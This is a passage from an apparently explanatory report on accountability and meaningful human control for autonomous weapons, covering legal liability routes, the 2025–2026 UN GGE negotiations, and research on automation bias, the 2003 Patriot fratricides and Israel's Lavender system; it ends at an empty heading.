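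States could close this gap by making it an offence to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly, whether or not anyone else commits a crime. This weakens the argument that the gap justifies a ban. The counter-argument is that the states most likely to use these weapons would have to agree to the new offence, and several of them, including the United States, Russia and China, have not joined the ICC.

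### The state that launched the munition

State responsibility avoids most of these problems. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is easy even though the machine chose the bus, because the officer who launched the munition belongs to the state's armed forces. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes a warring party responsible for everything its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it.

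The claimant must prove a breach, but usually not a guilty mind. The case over the dusk launch is strong because nobody checked the test results or shortened the mission, though both precautions were feasible. The case is weak for the careful twenty-minute launch on mostly empty roads. If no reasonable precaution would have revealed the flaw, there was probably no breach, since most lawyers judge an attack by what the attacker could reasonably have known. Some argue that a state should answer for any attack on civilians, even one caused by an honest mistake.

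Even a strong case may have no court to hear it. The International Court of Justice can hear a claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. If victims' families sue in their own courts, the attacking state can usually plead immunity. In 2012, the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity from lawsuits in Italian courts over crimes German forces committed in the Second World War.

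Payment therefore tends to depend on diplomacy. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. They settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the victims' families without accepting legal liability. The UN paid about $52 billion to people, companies and governments harmed by Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, but it could take the money from Iraq's oil revenue after Iraq was defeated.

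### War torts

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed another remedy in 2016, that states should pay for the harm autonomous weapons do even when no individual is guilty. She observed that such a weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Criminal law is badly suited to these cases because it exists to condemn wrongdoers. Crootof compared the cases to the factory and railway accidents that shaped modern tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause. She used the name "war torts" for serious violations of IHL that make a state responsible.

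The 2016 proposal still requires a violation of law, so the family of someone killed by an unforeseeable error might get no compensation. In 2022, Crootof widened it to cover lawful attacks too. The state would then owe compensation in every version of the bus strike, and the families would need to prove only that its attack caused their loss.

The wider version also avoids a perverse incentive. If an army had to pay for civilians killed by autonomous munitions but not for those killed by artillery, it would have a financial reason to use artillery, even where the autonomous munition was more accurate. The main objection is that a rich state might treat compensation as a fee for killing. Compensation also doesn't replace punishment when someone has been reckless. The scheme's greatest weakness is probably that no state has to join it.

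### The manufacturer

In many countries, a person injured by a defective product can sue its maker without proving negligence. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. The families could argue that software that mistakes a bus for an army truck has a defective design, though in many American courts they would have to show that a safer design was feasible. Under the European Union's revised product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. But a maker can generally escape liability for an unforeseeable error, meaning a defect that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available at the time.

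Military contractors have further defences. The leading American case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A US Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

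1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

It is uncertain how this test applies to a trained classifier. Suppose the army approved a specification of 99 percent accuracy on a set of test images, but nobody specified the internal features by which the network tells a truck from a bus. The families could argue that this specification was not reasonably precise, and the company could reply that the army examined the finished system and accepted it. The third condition at least gives the company a reason to report bad test results to the army.

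A defence based on wartime combat might end the case sooner. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that had helped build the warship's air-defence system. In 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. American law bars suits against the government over combat in wartime, and the court held that the companies could not be liable for the same strike either. It made no difference that the passengers were civilians whom the crew had mistaken for an enemy.

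Stop Killer Robots' *Mind the Gap* sets out similar obstacles in both criminal and civil law. It adds that even a successful case might not deter future harm or give victims retributive justice. A company that expects to pay damages may raise its price, which was one of the Supreme Court's reasons for protecting contractors in *Boyle*.

### The accountability paragraphs in the UN text

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 has five paragraphs on accountability. The first affirms that states, warring parties and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The second requires states to ensure individual accountability, partly by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. Under the third, states *should* provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training. Under the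 last two, they *must* prevent and suppress violations and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents, report them and act on the results.

These measures could make prosecution easier. An officer whose training covered the munition's problems at dusk can hardly claim she did not know about them, and a general who receives incident reports is on notice of the problems they describe.

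States reopened some of this wording in the last week of talks. On 3 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the Chair said that new wording on suppressing and investigating violations took more account of states' differing obligations. The Chair had also cut the investigation paragraph to its essentials so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters. According to a United Nations record of a later meeting, the Chair said that the report adopted the next day, 4 September, keeps a set of measures on responsibility and accountability. But Human Rights Watch says that other parts of the text lost their references to design and development, and to explainability and traceability, which were added after the December draft.

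The loss of traceability matters for the families. Britain argued on 2 September, in a debate transcribed by the United Nations, that engineers use the word to mean the ability to reconstruct a system's data and the logic behind its output, not the ability to trace a strike back to an accountable person. But an investigator may need to reconstruct the output before working out who was at fault. Without a record of the munition's camera images and how the software scored them, investigators may be unable to tell a known weakness from an unforeseeable flaw. In the same debate, Utrecht University and a partner institute proposed wording to ask states to keep records, such as operational logs, to review how a weapon had functioned.

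Human Rights Watch also objects that the final text narrows the applicable law from international law in general to IHL. In a transcribed UN session, Bangladesh had argued for the broader wording because state responsibility and international criminal law may also apply. The narrower wording leaves those rules out of the document that later negotiators are likely to start from, though it does not release any state from them.

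*Box V* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots to the March session, welcomed the sentence about machines but insisted that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Panama argued in September that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. Criminal law supports them, since a court judges the officer by what she knew and could have done. If she could neither predict the munition's behaviour nor stop it, a declaration that she remains responsible will not provide the proof needed to convict her.

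Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law is sufficient, ThePrint reported in March 2026. Türkiye took a similar position just before the report was adopted. According to a UN transcript, it would accept the paragraphs containing "must" only on the understanding that they reflect each state's existing obligations and create no new ones. The best argument for this view is that state responsibility already covers the strike on the bus, whether a person or a machine selected the target. A new treaty would not make a hostile government pay or hand over a general. But this argument does not address the reckless officer, who might be convicted under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard but probably not under the ICC's. Existing law also leaves most families without a court that can hear their claims.

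### Making the machine a legal person

One radical proposal is to make the machine itself liable. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which might then have to compensate for any damage they cause. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields objected in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission did not propose it.

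The law could treat an autonomous weapon as a legal person, because a legal person does not have to be a moral agent. A company can own property, make contracts and lose a lawsuit, though it feels nothing. In some countries a claimant can sue a ship and have a court sell it to pay the debt. If each munition came with a compensation fund, the families of people it killed could claim from the fund without proving that anyone was careless.

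However, all the practical benefit comes from the fund. A munition earns and owns nothing, and unlike a ship, it has usually destroyed itself by the time anyone sues. The state or the manufacturer would have to provide the money, and a law could make either pay directly. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use robot personhood to shield themselves from liability. An army might give its munitions a small fund and tell the families to sue the weapon, while the officer who chose a commuter road at dusk never appeared in court. The GGE's sentence about machines is meant to rule out that kind of transfer.

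The table applies each route to the bus. War torts remain a proposal, and the entry for them uses the wider version of 2022.

| Route | Proof needed | Likely result | Remedy for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime charge at the ICC | The officer meant to attack civilians or, at least, was virtually certain of hitting them | Probably fails, unless the search area itself shows intent | Prison for the officer; reparations if she is convicted |
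| Prosecution by the officer's own state | Recklessness or serious negligence, depending on the offence | Possible after the dusk launch, if the state is willing | Punishment, but often no compensation |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime, effective control, actual or expected knowledge, and a failure to act | Fails unless a human subordinate committed a crime | Prison for the commander; reparations if she is convicted |
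| State responsibility | Conduct attributable to the state, and a breach | Strong for the dusk launch, weak if everyone took care | Compensation, usually through diplomacy |
| Claim against the manufacturer | A defect that caused the deaths, and no contractor or combat defence | Courts in the United States would probably dismiss it | Damages if it succeeds |
| War tort | The state's attack caused the civilian harm | Succeeds even if the error was unforeseeable | Compensation from the state |

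## What meaningful human control requires

A court trying the officer after the bus strike would ask what she knew about the munition and what she could have done to prevent the deaths. Campaigners want armies to address both questions before launch by ensuring meaningful human control. This means that people know enough about a system, and have enough power over it, to direct its use of force and answer for the results.

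Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty rule on legal review, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 while criticising its own government's policy. It wanted such control over every individual attack. The people responsible would need adequate information about the target area and about why the system had proposed a particular object. They would have to be accountable for the outcome, and one of them would have to take a positive action to start the attack. In 2016 Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff explained the word "meaningful" by ruling out both a weapon that uses force with no human control and a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding what he is doing.

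Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, broke the idea into three components in 2015:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

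The officer who launched at dusk without reading the testers' warning made a conscious decision but not an informed one, because she lacked information she needed about the weapon. None of the components requires her to approve the final dive. Horowitz and Scharre warned against a standard so strict that weapons already in ordinary use would fail it.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase "meaningful human control" a philosophical basis in 2018. They borrowed from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who had argued twenty years earlier that a person can be in control of an action even if she could not have done otherwise. A learner driver who turns right for her own reasons is guiding the car, even if an instructor with a second set of controls would have forced the same turn had she hesitated. She is in control because the turn came from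 a way of deciding that is her own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these two requirements to systems of people, machines and procedures.

Their first condition is *tracking*. The whole system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between a person and the final effect. One test is to change the reasons and see whether the behaviour changes too. The officer sent the munition because army trucks were carrying ammunition to an attack. If the vehicle below is a bus, that reason no longer applies and there is a strong reason not to strike, so the munition should break off. It should also do so if the truck's crew surrender, or if the two sides agree a ceasefire an hour after launch. The munition fails all three checks unless its software detects the change or somebody can recall it.

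The munition does not have to understand these reasons. The condition applies to the whole arrangement, so people can also meet it without improving the software. If troops have closed a road to civilians and a drone has just filmed a military convoy on it, a fairly crude munition sent there for five minutes will behave much as the reasons require.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose an engineer knows that the munition confuses buses with trucks at dusk but doesn't know where the army will send it. The officer knows that she will have to answer for the mission but hasn't been told about the fault. Neither satisfies the condition,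 because one person must have both kinds of understanding. The army could satisfy it by giving the officer the test results and making sure she understood them.

On this account, the officer who watches the convoy, closes the road and sets a five-minute limit has more control than a soldier who must fire within two seconds whenever a light turns red, even though the soldier personally fires the weapon.

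The account does not settle whose reasons count. If an officer wants to kill everyone on a road, a weapon that does so follows her wishes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude this case by requiring the system to respond to *moral* reasons, but people at war often disagree about what those are. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ordered reasons by their distance from the action, from immediate intentions, such as a driver's intention to brake now, through longer-term plans, to a society's laws and values. For weapons, IHL is the obvious candidate for the most distant reasons, because an army has already accepted it.

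Neither tracking nor tracing sets a threshold, and neither guarantees that someone will deserve blame. If an undetectable flaw makes the munition strike a bus in full daylight, the system has failed to track the reason that mattered most. An officer still satisfies tracing if she understood the weapon as well as anyone could and accepted that she would answer for it. The families can then question her, though she may have done nothing wrong.

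### Limits that an officer can set

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), the ICRC and SIPRI translated human control into measures that a commander could apply. Some limit the weapon's targets, how long and over how wide an area it operates, and the scale of force it may use. Others control its surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out. The rest concern its users, who may need to supervise it and be able to stop it.

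The table shows the first kind applied to the two-hour search, again with invented figures. The software wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 1,000 when it looks for any military vehicle, and one in 20,000 when it looks only for tanks. Traffic is spread evenly across the area.

| Mission | Civilian vehicles examined | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| Original: any military vehicle, 100 square kilometres, two hours | 1,000 | 63% |
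| Tanks only | 1,000 | 5% |
| Twenty minutes | 167 | 15% |
| A quarter of the area | 250 | 22% |
| All three limits | 42 | 0.2% |

*Target type* has the largest effect in this example because few buses look like tanks, but limiting attacks to tanks also lets the army trucks carrying ammunition get through.

A limit on *duration* also meets Ireland's point that an operator's original assessment goes out of date.

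For *area*, location can matter more than size. Traffic is uneven, so the one quarter of the square that contains the commuter road might hold nearly all the buses.

A limit on the *number of engagements* gives people time to examine what the first attack hit before there is a second attack, though it does not make a mistake in the first attack less likely. The limit matters for a drone with four bombs or for twenty munitions launched together, but not for a single munition that destroys itself in its first attack.

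*Supervision* would require the munition to send back pictures clear enough to show a row of passenger windows, early enough for someone to react. The *power to stop* it lasts only as long as the radio link. If the munition abandons its attack when the link drops, jamming protects the enemy's trucks as well as the bus. If it continues, the officer can't stop it while the enemy is jamming the link.

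The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS contains most of these limits, but its wording on stopping a weapon is loose. Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism such as self-destruction. Because either option is enough, a munition that self-destructs after two hours would satisfy this provision even if nobody could stop it from hitting a bus at minute 110.

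### Three phrases and what they commit a state to

A government that accepts meaningful human control agrees that the quality of control matters, not just its presence. Under Article 36's original proposal, the government would also have to give up any weapon that did not allow such control over each attack. No weapons treaty defines meaningful human control, so a state could still dispute what counts as an individual attack. It might count a weapon's entire two-hour search for targets as one attack and argue that a person controlled it by launching the weapon.

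The United States prefers *appropriate levels of human judgment*, the standard in its own directive. An officer can exercise judgement at launch, and the phrase does not by itself require that she be able to intervene afterwards. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the appropriate level may vary with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A system defending a base against drones might need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city. American diplomats argue that IHL already requires human judgement where it matters, and that a fixed standard would handicap their forces against enemies who ignored it. At the March 2026 session they rejected the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. An officer could act in good faith and still know too little about the munition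 to foresee what it would do.

The Chair proposed *context-appropriate human judgement and control* as a compromise. The phrase keeps the word "control", which the campaigners wanted, and lets the amount and timing of control vary, which the United States wanted. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks for the peace movement, the Chair asked delegations whether the phrase meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selected its target. If so, a state that accepts the phrase promises to control the weapon's use but may exercise all of that control before launch.

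The standard's effect also depends on what happens when a weapon fails it. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a draft of November 2024 would have prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 draft contains no such prohibition. It states that this control "is needed" to comply with the law, and lists measures through which states "should" ensure it.

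### From the December draft to the final report

The December draft also moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records. This made the phrase look more like a new duty. Over the next nine months, and especially in the last week of talks, several governments pushed in the opposite direction. The table shows the main changes.

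| Subject | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict, in the Chair's summary; IHL alone, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
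| Stages covered | Design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
| Understanding | Weapons' capabilities, limits and effects "are understood" | Their use and effects "can be understood" |
| Permitted targets | Military objects only | Restriction missing from the July draft |
| Making and transferring unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" from both, with narrow exceptions | The Chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |

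The change in word order has practical consequences because, in "control and human judgment", "human" describes only the judgement. Israel, in a United Nations transcript from the last week, welcomed this because it thought the older phrase suggested continuous supervision. It argued that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Britain considers human mechanisms only one part of the controls an army may need. For instance, a timer that ends the munition's search after twenty minutes is a control, although no person applies it at that moment. Portugal had insisted that control must be human. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, also asked states to link "human" to both words.

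The new wording on understanding is a similar retreat. Article 36 (2025) had said that one of the draft's two main gaps was the lack of a clear duty on users to understand a system adequately. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair said when presenting his revision on 3 September that an understanding is difficult to ensure, and that the text would instead ensure that the weapon can be understood. Tracing also accepts a person who is only in a position to understand, but it requires a particular person. Under the new wording, a state might claim that a weapon "can be understood" because one engineer at the factory understands it.

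The final text no longer required predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. An officer can hardly anticipate the effects of an unpredictable munition, and the ICRC had told governments in August that testing, predictability and reliability were essential to meaningful human control.

Governments also disputed the list of operational limits. The December draft names target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. A version that the Chair circulated in the final week omitted the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Neither the Chair's summary of the final report nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions whether it was. The ICRC said that every autonomous weapon needs all of these limits, though the details will differ, and that they set no maximum area or duration. Canada said that the limits depend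 on context and are not cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that wording such as "inter alia" and "can limit" would make the safeguards optional.

Another sentence in the December draft calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari, writing for the Lieber Institute before the final session, said this could mean either that a human must answer for the assessment or that a human must carry out every part of it. He thinks only the first reading is tenable, because under the second no weapon that picks its own target could be lawful.

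Before the group adopted its report on 4 September, Türkiye stated how it interpreted the text, according to a United Nations transcript. It understood the references to control and human judgment to create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and not to require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the paragraph on mission parameters allows a system to act by itself, including to navigate and protect itself, within limits a human has already authorised.

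The ICRC might accept much of this. It told the same session that control over a weapon's effects is not a new standard, and that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control of the weapon. But the ICRC and Türkiye disagree about what existing law requires. The ICRC holds that users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of each attack, and that the listed measures are the minimum for doing so. Türkiye's statement does not commit it to anything that specific. According to a post listed by the Lieber Institute, the final report "does little more than reiterate" existing IHL, which would be true of the control paragraphs on Türkiye's reading. The report still gives governments common terms for asking each other how they limit a particular weapon.

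### Is the standard too vague?

Delegations repeatedly complained that the GGE's phrase was vague and that each government understood it differently. Some vagueness is normal in the law of war. Nobody has defined how many civilian deaths are "excessive" or which precautions are "feasible", yet armies train officers to apply both rules. Sari argues that a shallow definition of human control would be worse than none, because it could mislead the states that later have to work out the details.

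That is a fair defence of a general principle, but it works less well for a prohibition, because somebody has to decide which weapons are banned. Courts have at least begun to interpret "excessive", whereas each government would judge for itself whether its control was "appropriate". The operational limits help because, although they don't set a maximum duration, they require an army to choose one, which other people can then criticise.

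### Control spread across an army

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher who studied how armed forces choose targets, objected in 2019 that people in the debate look for control in the wrong place because they tend to picture one operator and one weapon. A fighter pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the building below. Other people have chosen the target, estimated the danger to civilians and selected the bomb. If meaningful human control required the pilot personally to know and decide everything, much of ordinary air warfare would not meet the standard.

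Many people take part in NATO's targeting procedure, as Sari describes it. Political guidance sets out which sets of targets the forces may consider. Analysts find possible targets, gather information about them and test the intelligence. Others confirm that each one is a lawful objective, and staff then nominate and rank the targets. Just before the strike, the crew must establish that the object in front of them is the approved target.

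Tracking and tracing accommodate this well, since they apply to the whole arrangement and allow the person who understands it to be anywhere in the chain. Britain similarly warned in Geneva that concentrating on one moment in a weapon's life would miss important forms of control. But the pilot's case differs from the munition's because someone, though not the pilot, chose and checked that particular building. None of the officers who approved the munition's search for military vehicles, however many there were, considered the bus. Ekelhof's argument is a good reason to look beyond the operator, but it doesn't show that an organisation has controlled an attack merely because many of its members contributed.

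### Guns that must fire within seconds

One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement for as long as a system was operating. Singapore replied that in air defence, nobody has time to intervene meaningfully when a missile is seconds away, and that constant control seems to contradict the idea of autonomy. Few governments with warships would accept the standard if it ruled out air-defence guns that many navies have relied on for decades.

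The best reply is that control over effects does not require anyone to intervene in the seconds an attack lasts. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping Killer Robots*, argued that such guns differ from the weapons at issue because they are fixed to a ship or trailer, fire at objects, and repeat preprogrammed actions within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings. The crew has therefore exercised most of its control before a missile appears. The ICRC also pointed out that the paragraph on stopping a weapon contains the word "can", so a user must be able to switch it off but need not do so. This leaves a narrower disagreement with Singapore over whether it is enough to be able to switch the gun off between attacks but not during one. For a gun on the open sea it probably is, because the crew's earlier choices leave little for it to hit by mistake.

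### A gun, a radar-hunter and a list

A ship's close-in defence gun does well on every account of meaningful human control if its crew uses it carefully. It responds to the threat it was installed to stop, because it fires at fast objects approaching the ship. Its officers know what it can do and expect to answer for it. It is bad at telling a missile from a friendly aircraft, so the crew must keep aircraft away or leave automatic mode off when they are near. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both of the aircraft's crew survived. People had control over when to let the gun fire, and investigators blamed an officer who had given the order too early.

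A radar-hunting munition such as the Harpy only partly meets the tracking condition. It attacks only signals that match its library, so it responds fairly well to the difference between military and civilian objects. But if the enemy has parked the radar beside a block of flats, the munition cannot detect the flats from the signal, so it cannot respond to this reason not to attack. An officer can make up for this by sending it over an area of desert for half an hour, with a library limited to one type of military radar. If she sent it over a city for six hours, it would fail the tracking condition, and she could not limit its effects as the ICRC requires. An American officer might defend either launch as showing an appropriate level of judgement, although her lawyers would find the second hard to defend.

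When an operator approves a machine's list, a human makes every final decision. Wolf notes in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* that these systems have a human in the loop by definition but may still contribute to attacks on civilians. The best-known example is Israel's Lavender, which proposed people as targets in Gaza. Verfassungsblog (2024) explains that the army gave Lavender data on known Hamas members and had it find features they shared, such as belonging to certain chat groups or often changing phones. Lavender then looked for the same features in the wider population. Six Israeli intelligence officers said anonymously that the army relied almost entirely on Lavender to identify targets. The army has said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

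Whether that is meaningful control depends on what the operator knows and can do. If she sees only a name and a score, she cannot tell a fighter from a neighbour in the same chat group, and her approval does not make the system more responsive to the difference. She also fails Article 36's original test because she does not know why the machine proposed this person. The Lieber Institute points out that an approval on file records an authorisation but does not establish that the commander understood the recommendation. If she has the underlying evidence, time to check it and the authority to refuse, the same arrangement could satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions better than any weapon that searches for targets by itself.

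The GGE's control paragraphs apply to the gun and to the Harpy while it searches, but not to the target list, however little its operator knows, because the group's characterisation excludes systems that only recommend targets. An army could therefore avoid those paragraphs by adding a person to approve each strike, and the weapon would legally count as under human control even if no one had asked how that person made decisions.

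## Whether human supervision works in practice

Researchers can test how well people supervise machines, and armed forces have learned about it from accidents. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An officer who approves a strike on a bus because her screen labels it a truck makes an error of commission. If she overlooks a bus beside the target because the software raised no alert, she makes an error of omission. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. The crew of the *Vincennes* did something like this when they disregarded their ship's data on the airliner.

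### Why people defer to machines

A heavy workload leaves people less attention for each recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. With it, twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but twenty people cannot check as much by hand. Time pressure has a similar effect, because someone with ten seconds may have time to read the machine's answer but not to work out their own.

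Past success also builds trust, so better software can make people worse at supervising it. An operator whose system has been right 200 times in a row learns that checking it is usually wasted effort. Kahn and her colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

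A reviewer who sees only the image that misled the software, or only a score, has no independent information to check the software's answer against. Even good independent information may not be enough. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people performed a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Some followed its wrong recommendations even when completely reliable instruments in front of them contradicted the aid.

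### Experiments with aircraft and AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and participants learned whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

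People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched to its answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity seems to make people trust AI too readily, though some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

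Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

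This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training works. The cadets volunteered, had done much better in the practice rounds and took the test three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI but acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested. That is sensible if the army's tests are honest and relevant, but it gives the people who write the test reports a lot of influence over what officers believe.

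The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds analysed closely matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include rounds where participants had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

### Whether people and AI do better together

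Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments, few of them military. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

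Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis* with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and reached a similar result. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone. The margin of error around that shortfall overlaps with the margin around the 0.23 found earlier, so the update doesn't show that the shortfall has grown. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers.

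These findings give no general reason to remove people. The 2024 analysis found gains where people outperformed the software, as human analysts did at recognising objects in tests of Maven. But both analyses average across tasks measured by speed, accuracy and even creative quality, so they cannot show how often a supervisor would miss a single error that kills many people.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

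American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, one destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

According to the British inquiry into the Tornado, the Patriot's software classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery received no friendly identification signal from the aircraft. Its crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have contradicted the software's classification.

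A Pentagon advisory panel concluded in 2005 that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. Horowitz and Kahn similarly describe a series of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The soldiers had the authority to hold fire but lacked a good reason to doubt the machine and the time to look for one.

### Lavender in Gaza

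Much less is certain about Israel's Lavender. Six intelligence officers described it anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their accounts in the magazine *+972* in April 2024. They alleged that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army approved its wide use after a check of several hundred results found about 90 percent correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. If a 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had only a loose connection to militant groups or none.

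The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Both sides agree that Lavender exists, but they dispute what it did and how carefully people checked its output.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think the account of reviews lasting only seconds was probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, automation bias is the wrong explanation, because the reviewers were applying a policy rather than deferring to a machine. More attentive reviewers might then have changed little, since commanders had already accepted the risk of error.

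### What a reviewer would have to catch

The earlier search of a region with 100,000 vehicles shows how many errors human reviewers may have to catch. The classifier flagged 2,930 vehicles as military, 1,980 of them wrongly. If reviewers catch 30 percent of the errors, they reject 594 civilian vehicles and approve the other 1,386. Even if they also approve all 950 military vehicles, most of the targets they approve are civilian. For 95 percent of the approved targets to be military, they would have to catch 97.5 percent of the errors.

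In the table, slower reviews catch more errors, and reviewers never reject a military vehicle by mistake. The review times and catch rates are invented.

| Time per flag | Errors caught | Civilian vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are right | Reviewers needed to finish in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 30% | 1,386 | 41% | About 2 |
| 5 minutes | 80% | 396 | 71% | About 31 |
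| 30 minutes | 98% | 40 | 96% | About 183 |

Extra time helps a reviewer only if she has something else to look at, such as footage from another angle, a record of where the vehicle has been, or a report from a soldier who can see it. Half an hour with the same blurred image might barely improve her answer. Adding reviewers does not solve this either. Eleven people who each caught 30 percent of the errors independently would together miss only about 2 percent, but people who study the same image tend to miss the same things.

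Software may also recognise an object correctly without showing whether it should be attacked. Shabibi describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but this did not show whether the men inside were a threat. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

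Using the weapon where there are fewer civilians does more good than any review in the table. In the area that most civilians had left, only 10 of 485 flags were wrong. A reviewer there might well stop paying attention, because she would see about 48 correct flags for every error. But even if she missed every error, she would approve 10 civilian vehicles instead of 1,386.

### The strike on a school in Iran

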